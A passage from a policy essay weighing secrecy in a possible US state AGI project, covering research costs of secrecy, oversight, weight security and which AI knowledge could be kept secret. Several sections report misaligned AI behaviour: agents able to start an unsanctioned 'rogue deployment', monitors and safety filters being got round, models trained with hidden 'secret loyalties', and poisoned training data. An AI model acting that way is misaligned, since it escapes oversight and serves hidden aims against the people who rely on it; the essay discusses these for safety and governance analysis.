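Her distinction is convincing, but she assumes that companies can keep a finished attack safe. If they can't, stopping the work before it is finished is the only secure form of careful disclosure. Whether the pause makes sense therefore depends largely on the companies' security, which outsiders know little about.

The pause does more harm the longer it lasts. One of Reuters's sources said it had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. In that time, the company could have been learning which systems would fail first and how much computing power an attack would need. Defenders need both facts to decide what to replace first. The other source said officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. A clearance rule would exclude most non-citizens, including many of the people best able to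 do the research. Some would presumably continue it elsewhere, as the Israeli researchers of 1987 could have done.

The NSA could get most of what it wants with a narrower rule. Companies would report serious weaknesses to the agency at once and keep the methods secret for a fixed period, while a small group inside each company continued the research under tight security. Software companies already accept something similar from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other firms' products and normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Replacing the cryptography in banks, power stations and satellites would take far longer than 90 days, so the deadline could be a year or two. To stop a temporary delay from becoming permanent, the agency could extend the deadline only by explaining to a court or an outside panel which systems were still exposed.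 The rule would not satisfy Soghoian, because a Chinese laboratory that found the same weakness would not have to wait for the deadline.

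## What does secrecy cost in research speed, safety and accountability?

Between July 1940 and the summer of 1945, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 inventions secret, roughly one in 25 of those it received. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders at once, which allowed the economist Daniel Gross to measure the harm the secrecy had done. His study is probably the best evidence on the question, although it concerns inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber rather than AI.

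### Inventions under secrecy orders

Officials from four agencies reviewed the sensitive applications, and the office issued an order if any one agency asked for it. Inventors could not appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 secret applications in government archives, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the mass release did not cover them.

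Officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would hide the damage. Gross instead used differences in how long secrecy lasted. A secrecy order on a 1940 application could last five years, while one on a 1945 application lasted a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents of the same type, then checked whether longer secrecy went with fewer later inventions on the same subject, as measured by citations.

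Secrecy reduced follow-up invention when a patent's owner had no government research contract. Among these owners, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference appeared mainly in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Inventors eventually built on the hidden ideas, but a round of follow-up work was missing. Gross found no such loss for government contractors, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with people they needed to work with.

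Companies with a high share of secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, which cannot be seen in the data. Secrecy also seems to have delayed new products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

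The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions secret, at least from the public. New words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. But word counts can't detect spying. In late 1944 Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet agents a proximity fuse, which sets off a shell near its target and was one of the most closely guarded devices of the war.

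### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War tested what happens when scientists lose access to other people's results. Journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists whose fields had depended on the best research from the enemy side with those whose fields had depended on research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914 the biochemists' paper output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'.

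Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The most productive scientists lost the most. War disrupts science in many ways, but Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they allowed for the intensity of the fighting. Citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to research from home. Citations to older enemy work did not fall in the same way, so the scientists had probably not seen the new papers.

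Both studies suggest that secrecy would mostly harm people outside the project. The project's own staff would be more like Gross's contractors, and they could still read Chinese and university papers. University groups, small companies and allied countries would be in the position of the biochemists, who lost access to the work they depended on. However, the leading American companies stopped publishing their best methods around 2023, so outsiders have already lost much of what a state project would hide. The delays of three or four years are also hard to convert into AI terms, because most training methods don't stay in use that long.

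Defenders of secrecy can use the same evidence to argue that it would bring a large benefit. If losing the best foreign research cut the biochemists' output by 30 per cent, withholding American research might slow Chinese laboratories by a similar amount. But Chinese researchers probably depend less on American results than the biochemists did on German ones, because Chinese developers now publish many detailed methods of their own.

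### What a closed project would gain and lose in speed

A state project that merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would start with an advantage, because it could combine what each knows and use all the chips on one plan. The companies now hide their methods and failed experiments from one another, so they presumably make many of the same mistakes. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accepts that pooled computing power would speed up the work. But it expects more bureaucracy and less innovation, and considers the net effect unclear.

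The gain from sharing old secrets comes only once, whereas a slower pace of research does more harm every month. Suppose pooling puts the project H months ahead of where the best company would have been, and secrecy then makes its progress slower than that company's by a fraction s. The head start lasts

H / s

months. A six-month head start lasts five years if secrecy slows the work by 10 per cent, but only one year if it slows the work by half. Nobody has measured s for an AI project. Szilard would have put it high for the Manhattan Project, while Groves, who thought compartments kept people at their own jobs, would have put it below zero.

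The effect of secrecy on research depends heavily on whom the project could hire. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and most of the leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees abroad. Some are now citizens, but a strict rule would still exclude many good people. The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started up the first reactor in December 1942. Employing foreigners was a risk, since the spy Klaus Fuchs came with the British mission, but three other spies, Hall, Greenglass and Koval, were born in the United States. A citizenship rule would have excluded both Fermi and Fuchs, but not the other three spies.

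In June, Harrigan (2026), a Republican member of Congress from North Carolina, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the Pentagon assess a centralised, highly secure AGI project and consider borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for Restricted Data. The amendment would also send the Pentagon's AGI staff to work at leading AI companies and laboratories for at least 90 days at a time to keep their skills current. These rotations are a sensible way to avoid falling behind, but staff could carry ideas into and out of the secret project.

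AI systems that do research may make recruitment less important. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had a fourfold average gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. Agents don't need visas and can't leave for a rival, so the case for a closed project is stronger now than it was in 2024.

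But thousands of copies of one model probably share many of its blind spots, so they are a better substitute for outside labour than for outside criticism. Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A project that had kept the result secret would not have received those proofs.

### Checking whether the models are safe

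AI companies already use their newest models for some time before outsiders can examine them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that competition may lead companies to release less and keep more for themselves. A state project could extend this private period indefinitely.

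The main worry is that a model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a company uses such a model to write code and train the next one, the model could weaken the company's security or pass its faults on to its successor. In February and March 2026, METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their best internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made the deployment very hard to stop, but METR expected doing so to become substantially easier for them within months.

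Outside testers have found faults that AI companies missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers, given unreleased versions of safety filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, found ways around them, including requests written in cipher. The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. All of these testers worked with confidential material, so their success is better evidence for outside testing than for publication.

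It's less clear how much safety researchers lose by not knowing what goes on inside the companies. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* reports that some employees moderately changed their views on the danger of misalignment after learning inside information, while others said it made little difference. If the second group is right, outsiders can do much useful research on public models. That would become harder if a state project's models were several generations ahead of public ones.

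Incident reports help other operators avoid the same accident. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals after its cooling failed. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989, so until then engineers abroad who stored similar waste had no official account to learn from.

Publishing has dangers too. Charnock and colleagues concede that if a company revealed that it was shifting its chips to internal research, rivals might speed up their own. A detailed description of a safeguard could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around it. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and auditors in confidence.

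In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects that a few dozen people inside a secret project would have to judge whether its AI was safe, under pressure to believe that it was. He wants developers to publish their best internal test scores and their argument that the system is safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to it. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He would still keep the weights from terrorists.

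Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race between developers worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn the important facts by spying. He may be too confident about this, since publishing test scores would help any rival without a good spy, much as the release of o1-preview helped DeepSeek. But a developer can often publish an argument about a system's safety without revealing how it made the system capable.

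Secret organisations can also have good safety records. The US Navy has run reactors of classified design at sea since 1955 and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident that harmed people or the environment. A single AI project could also use its lead to slow down at a dangerous stage, which a company with close competitors might not dare to do. But the Navy's engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, and nobody can yet predict the aims of a large AI model in that way. Outside criticism therefore matters more in AI, where insiders do not yet know how to solve this problem.

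### Power without witnesses

Secret AI could also give great power to the few people with clearance to use it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group might seize control of a country. A leader whose AI systems can plan, hack and run weapons no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse. Someone inside the project could train the models with a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve one person. If the army and the civil service then relied on those models, the loyalty would spread through the government.

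Rival companies provide some protection against a hidden loyalty because each has the skill to examine the others' models. A single secret project would remove that check. Its own AI systems would probably do much of the auditing, and they might share the hidden loyalty. Kokotajlo adds that a project's leaders would have good reason to involve the president early. If an employee then tried to raise the alarm, the president would be more likely to see them as a traitor than as a whistleblower.

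Supporters of a state project can reply that a few unelected company executives already hold great power, whereas a president answers to voters and Congress. A president is more accountable than a chief executive, but only if voters and Congress can find out what the project does. Supporters can also argue that sharing dangerous abilities widely would arm criminals. Forethought agrees that some abilities, especially military ones, should stay secret, but wants several separate bodies to have access to them.

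Secrecy in the nuclear programme often kept people from learning about the risks officials imposed on them. On 2 December 1949, officials at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, hundreds of times as much as escaped in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They wanted to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants, which was a real military need. But they did not warn people nearby, who could take in the iodine through milk, and the public learned of the release only in 1986. In 1947, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission had told staff to keep documents on human radiation experiments secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Current rules forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But officials also decide what to classify, and people who cannot see a document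 will struggle to show that it was wrongly classified.

This secrecy eventually harmed the government as well. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, needless secrecy about fallout from weapons tests probably did much to destroy public trust in the AEC. Secrecy may also have affected the 1960 presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against the gap, but his opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, could not cite it, and he lost very narrowly.

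### Inspectors, auditors and Congress

Existing AI rules do little to expose secret work to outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three gaps in American and European rules. The rules may not clearly cover models used only inside a company, they check models at a single moment although the models keep changing, and they leave regulators knowing less than developers do. All three problems would probably be worse in a secret government project.

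METR's review was voluntary. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered minor or hard to defend. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies. Inspectors of a state project would need a legal right of entry rather than voluntary access.

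Inspectors would also need to see more than the finished model. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could study the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. An inspector who saw only a demonstration of a state project's model could easily miss a secret loyalty.

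The Federation of American Scientists would use cleared research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres would be suitable judges of a private developer because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department would lead the project that Harrigan wants it to study. The centres work for the department, so they would be inspecting their own customer.

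Congress could inspect the project itself, although very few of its members knew about the Manhattan Project during the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then required the AEC to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed. The committee had access to secrets and considerable power over the programme, but it came to promote nuclear energy as much as supervise it, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI project would probably do better with two or more committees with different interests. Harrigan's amendment would require regular reports, with a classified annex, to the armed services committees of both houses, which tend to favour military programmes.

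Employees can also report abuses that inspectors miss. A draft bill from Representative Obernolte's office, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), includes independent audits and would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. In a secret project, whistleblowers would need someone they could legally talk to, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, because taking classified evidence to a newspaper could send them to prison.

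All these people would depend on their clearances, which the government can take away. In 1949 a committee under Oppenheimer advised the AEC against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 officials listed that opposition among their charges against him, and the AEC revoked his clearance the next year. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. Congress could protect inspectors from the same treatment by appointing them for fixed terms and requiring a judge's approval before the project could remove one.

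Each inspector could leak or spy, but a few dozen would add little to the risk from a staff of hundreds or thousands. The spies who did the most damage at Los Alamos all worked there.

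## Which parts of frontier AI knowledge could a state project keep secret?

Some kinds of knowledge in a state project would stay secret far longer than others. How long something stays secret depends on how many people need it for their work, whether it fits in a sentence or fills a large file, whether a released product reveals it, how easily others can find it for themselves, and what a rival needs to use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar list to judge how hard a technique is to protect.

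### Model weights

Nobody can rediscover a model's weights, because separate training runs never produce the same billions of numbers. Rivals usually match a model's abilities within months, but they can get its weights only through a theft, a leak or a release.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights partly because terabytes of data are easier to guard than ideas. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

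| Level | Attacker | Typical resources | Some of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Good passwords and a second login check |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
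| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | No connection to any outside network; eight independent layers |

At level 5 nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and staff would leave a serious fault unrepaired rather than plug in an outside device. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights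 to a few tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets researchers run a model without being able to copy it would make the dispute over access less important.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned level 5 into a draft standard with advice from security staff at several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, and physically limit how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, like those of Kimi K3, and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole file out would take

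1.4 × 10¹² bytes / 10⁵ bytes per second = 1.4 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 162 days, which gives guards a good chance to notice. A page describing a new training method would get out in a few hundredths of a second. A limit this tight would suit a state project better than a company that sends answers to millions of customers. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may rule out training one model across several sites, unless staff carry encrypted disks between them.

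American companies are well short of level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3, which is not meant to stop a foreign state, and some may have been below that until recently. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's level 2 forbids. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The group seems to have used the model rather than copied its weights, but a contractor with access to the weights would be a similar weakness.

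Anthropic itself does not seem satisfied with the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve that security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was too slow, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

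The task force that wrote the draft standard wants level 5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and specially designed chips take years to produce. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. A state project that started in 2027 would therefore probably train its first models before it could protect them from the attackers it feared most. It would still have some advantages over a company, because the government already has secure sites and a clearance system. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough.

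### Training code and full recipes

A full recipe consists of the training software, the mixture and order of the data, and many settings that engineers have tuned to work together. It can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Hundreds of people may need some part of it, but few need the whole. Rivals can learn little of the recipe from the finished model. They are unlikely to reproduce it exactly, but they don't need to if a different recipe works as well.

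A stolen recipe is also harder to use than stolen weights. The thief needs chips and engineers for a new training run, and some of the code may suit only the original owner's machines. For example, some of the files Linwei Ding took from Google described chips that Google designed for its own data centres.

Compartments protect a training recipe fairly well because most people need only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses data for the next model, asks how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under modest security, the head of the training team sends her only a summary. Under stricter rules, each team also has a codename,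 and software records the transfer and alerts the security staff.

Under the strictest rules, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people inside a closed facility write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a disk. Answering a question that once took one message might now take days, and research involves many such questions.

AI assistants make compartments harder to maintain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets when answering another team's question. To be most useful, coding agents would need to move freely between compartments, as the spy George Koval did while monitoring radiation at Oak Ridge. If a state project confined each agent to one compartment, it would lose some of the speed that makes agents useful.

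### Single insights

An extremely valuable algorithmic insight can be very short. Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were "a few lines of code". He was asking the government for more help against Chinese espionage, so he had a reason to pick a striking example. But the transformer can also be explained in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

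Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essays, expected American companies to be years ahead if they could protect their insights, and thought this could easily be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. If methods improve threefold a year, a lead of t years in insights is worth

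3^t

times as much computing power. A tenfold advantage takes a lead of about 2.1 years and a hundredfold advantage about 4.2 years, whereas a four-month lead is worth only about 1.4 times. The lags that testers have measured so far are mostly months. They also reflect differences in chips and data, so they are a rough guide to insights alone. But Aschenbrenner's figure depends on secrecy stretching a lead of months into one of years, which is exactly what his critics doubt.

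A few insights also account for most of the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The many smaller innovations they tested or found in other studies explained less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more computing power. Keeping many small innovations secret would therefore protect much less than hiding one new design as important as the transformer. A rival with few chips might also be unable to tell how good such a design was, so the results of the largest experiments may be worth guarding more closely than the design itself.

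People are the weakest point. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about foreign agents recruiting staff, and about employees accidentally revealing something at a conference or a party. This is a small group's judgement rather than a count of actual leaks, but it fits what happened in the Manhattan Project. A company can't always confine an insight to the people who discovered it, because other engineers often need it to do their work.

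AI companies already compartmentalize some of their research. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic limited how many people knew about each of its "compute multipliers", methods that make training more efficient. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had used "information tenting" while developing o1. Staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. This may have helped protect the method, but it did not hide the project, since Reuters reported on Q* ten months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

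### Data and training environments

Training data fills very large files, and only some of it can be recovered from a finished model. Developers increasingly add training environments, which are simulated tasks paired with software that checks the result. One such task is repairing a broken program. Rivals can build their own environments for common tasks or buy environments from the same suppliers.

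Companies that supply training data are a weak point for secrecy. Scale AI, for instance, prepared training data for several leading developers. When Meta bought nearly half the company in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with it. The same month, Business Insider found that Scale had left documents about its clients' projects in files that anyone with the link could open. Lawsuits also reveal how developers get their data. In a copyright case that year, a judge's ruling described how Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books.

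A state project could produce more of its own data, but it would still need some from outside. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide corrupted examples in outside data to make the model misbehave later, and that nobody has a reliable way to detect them. The researchers propose isolating all outside data until software and people have checked it.

The government's own classified records, such as measurements from weapons tests, would be the easiest data to protect. Officials already know how to guard them, and a rival could not recreate most of them. These records would also give the project abilities that no amount of public data could provide.

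### Test results and the existence of a capability

The fact that a model can do something new can be passed on in one sentence, and it is useful to a rival even if the method isn't stolen. The project's leaders, its testers and some officials have to know it, and outside inspectors would too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require evaluators inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

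Companies have kept new capabilities secret only briefly. In late March 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Fortune reported that the company had left a draft of the announcement in an unsecured store of web files. Anthropic has also disclosed new capabilities on purpose. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes a 186-page safety report from August that revealed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the better one a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller step than Mythos Preview, and said its staff used it heavily. Rivals learned that the advance was moderate, but not how to reproduce it.

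A state project that released nothing could hide its results for longer. But it would have to reveal something to warn defenders about a danger or to use a new ability to deter an enemy. It could more safely keep secret the questions it uses to test models, which would also stop developers from tuning their models to them.

### What the model discovers

A discovery such as a new code-breaking method may fit in a few pages, and at first only a handful of people need to see it. A rival may need very little to use it. If the discovery is a flaw that somebody has to repair, more people learn of it. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they found in common cryptography are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so any capable model might find them too.

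Discoveries about engineered things may stay secret longer. A model might design a new material that works only after many adjustments in a factory, and the project could keep those adjustments secret even if another laboratory had the same basic idea. A software flaw, by contrast, needs to stay secret only until it is repaired.

The table brings these answers together. The last column gives rough judgements, and a single successful spy could cut any of them short.

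| Part | Who must know it | Form | Does a product reveal it? | Can rivals find it themselves? | What a rival needs to use it | Likely life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Perhaps tens who could copy them; many more users | A file of a terabyte or more | No, though distillation copies some abilities | Not the file, but equal ability within months | Chips to run the model | Years with level 5 security; uncertain without it |
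| Full recipe | Hundreds know parts, few the whole | Many files | Very little | Rarely in full, but another recipe may do | Chips and skilled engineers | A year or more |
| Single insight | Dozens to hundreds | A sentence or a few lines of code | Sometimes | Often | Chips and skill to apply it | Months, occasionally years |
| Data and environments | Staff and suppliers | Large files | Partly | Yes for common tasks, no for government records | Chips and a model to train | Months for common tasks, decades for classified records |
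| Test results and existence | Leaders, testers, officials, inspectors | A sentence | Yes, at once | They may already suspect it | Nothing | Until release or first visible use |
| Discoveries | A small team, then those who make repairs | A few pages | Only if someone acts on it | Often, for obvious targets | Sometimes only a computer | Months for mathematics, longer for manufacturing details |

### How long an insight might survive

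A simple calculation shows how much the number of rivals matters. Suppose each of n rivals has the same chance p of rediscovering an insight in any month. If the rivals work independently, the chance that the secret survives m months is

(1 − p)^(n × m)

If four rivals each have a 5 per cent chance of learning the secret in any month, the probability that it stays secret for a year is 0.95^48, or about 9 per cent. With one rival, it is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the monthly chance, and it surely differs from one insight to another.

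| Monthly chance for each rival | One rival, one year | Four rivals, six months | Four rivals, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

The assumption that rivals work independently is doubtful, because they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and try similar ideas. If four rivals, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding an insight in a given month, were so alike that they always found it together, the chance of the secret lasting a year would be 54 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if they worked independently. The true figure probably lies between the two.

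It also matters that nobody knows in advance how hard an insight is to find. Suppose an insight is equally likely to be a hard one, with a 1 per cent monthly chance for each rival, or an easy one, with a 9 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of surviving a year against four rivals is now

(0.99^48 + 0.91^48) / 2 ≈ 31%

The hard insights account for nearly all of that. If a project has kept an insight secret for a year, it therefore has good reason to think the insight is a hard one and still worth guarding.

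A rival's monthly chance of finding a method can also jump, as it probably did for o1's method when OpenAI released o1-preview. If a release raises that chance from 5 to 20 per cent for each of four rivals, the probability that the method stays secret for the next three months falls from 54 to 7 per cent. A state project that wanted to protect a method would do best to hide the result as well.

### Two AI items under the Smyth Report's tests

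Smyth and Tolman's three release tests give another way to choose what to hide. In brief, an item could be released if it was valuable, if it was already known or easy to guess, and if it either had no real use for making bombs or could be worked out within a year by fifteen people in a college laboratory. For AI, "causing serious harm" could replace "making bombs" in the third test.

The first item is the idea behind o1, rewarding a model for reaching answers that software can check. In October 2024, just after o1-preview came out, the idea was clearly valuable to American researchers. Competent scientists could guess it once they knew that something like it had worked, as DeepSeek soon showed. A small university group could probably have found it within a year. Jiayi Pan's group at Berkeley later reproduced the basic effect cheaply, although it had DeepSeek's paper to follow. The idea therefore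 passes all three tests. A year earlier it might have failed the second test, because rivals did not yet know that the method would work so well.

The second item is a complete attack on a widely used encryption system. It passes the first test because it would interest mathematicians. Experts have known that weaknesses exist since the government's warning in December 2026, but it isn't clear that they could work out the attack. The attack could cause harm, so it could pass the third test only if fifteen people could find it in a year. In 1945, fifteen people would have struggled to solve a difficult mathematical problem that quickly, but a university group with a good AI model might now manage it.

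If the group could, and experts could also guess the method, the tests would allow the project to publish a tool for forging software updates before anyone had replaced the encryption. Smyth and Tolman could use a lenient rule because a reader of their report still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. An AI version would also have to require that the information be harmless without some scarce material or that defenders have had time to make repairs.

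Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reports that Tolman's committee of scientists, which set the first general declassification policy, considered listing "information that cannot be kept secret" among the reasons for release but decided against it. The committee did accept that officials should release what others could easily find by theory or a minor experiment.

### A small secret area or a large one

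A state project could guard a short list of secrets very strictly or classify nearly everything it did. The size of the secret area affects how many people know each secret. If k people know it and each has a chance q of leaking it in a year, it escapes a leak for that year with probability

(1 − q)^k

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 95 per cent with 50 people and 37 per cent with 1,000. The table combines these figures with the chance that four rivals fail to rediscover the secret. All the inputs are again illustrative.

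| Chance that the secret survives a year | 50 people know it | 1,000 people know it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy insight (5% a month for each rival) | 8% | 3% |
| Hard insight (1% a month for each rival) | 59% | 23% |

Tight control more than doubles the chance of keeping a hard secret, but an easy one will probably get out whatever the project does. Strict rules for easy secrets would slow research for almost no gain and spread the guards' attention over more material. Justice Potter Stewart warned in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because people stop taking the label seriously.

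The strongest argument for blanket secrecy is that nobody can identify the important secrets in time, as happened with the transformer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also doubt that a company can rely on guarding a few obviously valuable secrets, since a small, ordinary-looking trick may turn out to matter most. A rival might also assemble something useful from many details that are harmless on their own. Even a list of what is secret would help a spy. Tolman's committee wanted to give each reviewer only the relevant part of the declassification guide, because the full guide would have revealed the outline of the whole project.

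A short automatic delay would answer much of this objection. The project could keep every result from its largest training runs confidential for 90 days while its scientists assess the result's value. An official would then have to either put the result on the secret list, with a reason and an end date, or lift the restriction. The list would include the weights, the full recipes for the best models, classified data, hard-to-discover insights behind a dangerous new ability, and discoveries that defenders had not yet dealt with. Most safety research would never go on the list, and general training methods would come off it once a product or a foreign paper had revealed them.

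This would take a lot of reviewing. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission used about 120 scientists and engineers to review some 1,200 documents. An AI project might run that many experiments in a week. AI systems could do the first sorting, but they would need access to every compartment, so the project would have to guard them as closely as the weights. Officials would also be tempted to extend every deadline, since they would be blamed for a harmful release but seldom for research that secrecy prevented. A rule that made results public by default, unless a named person signed to keep them secret, would at least make needless secrecy easier to trace.
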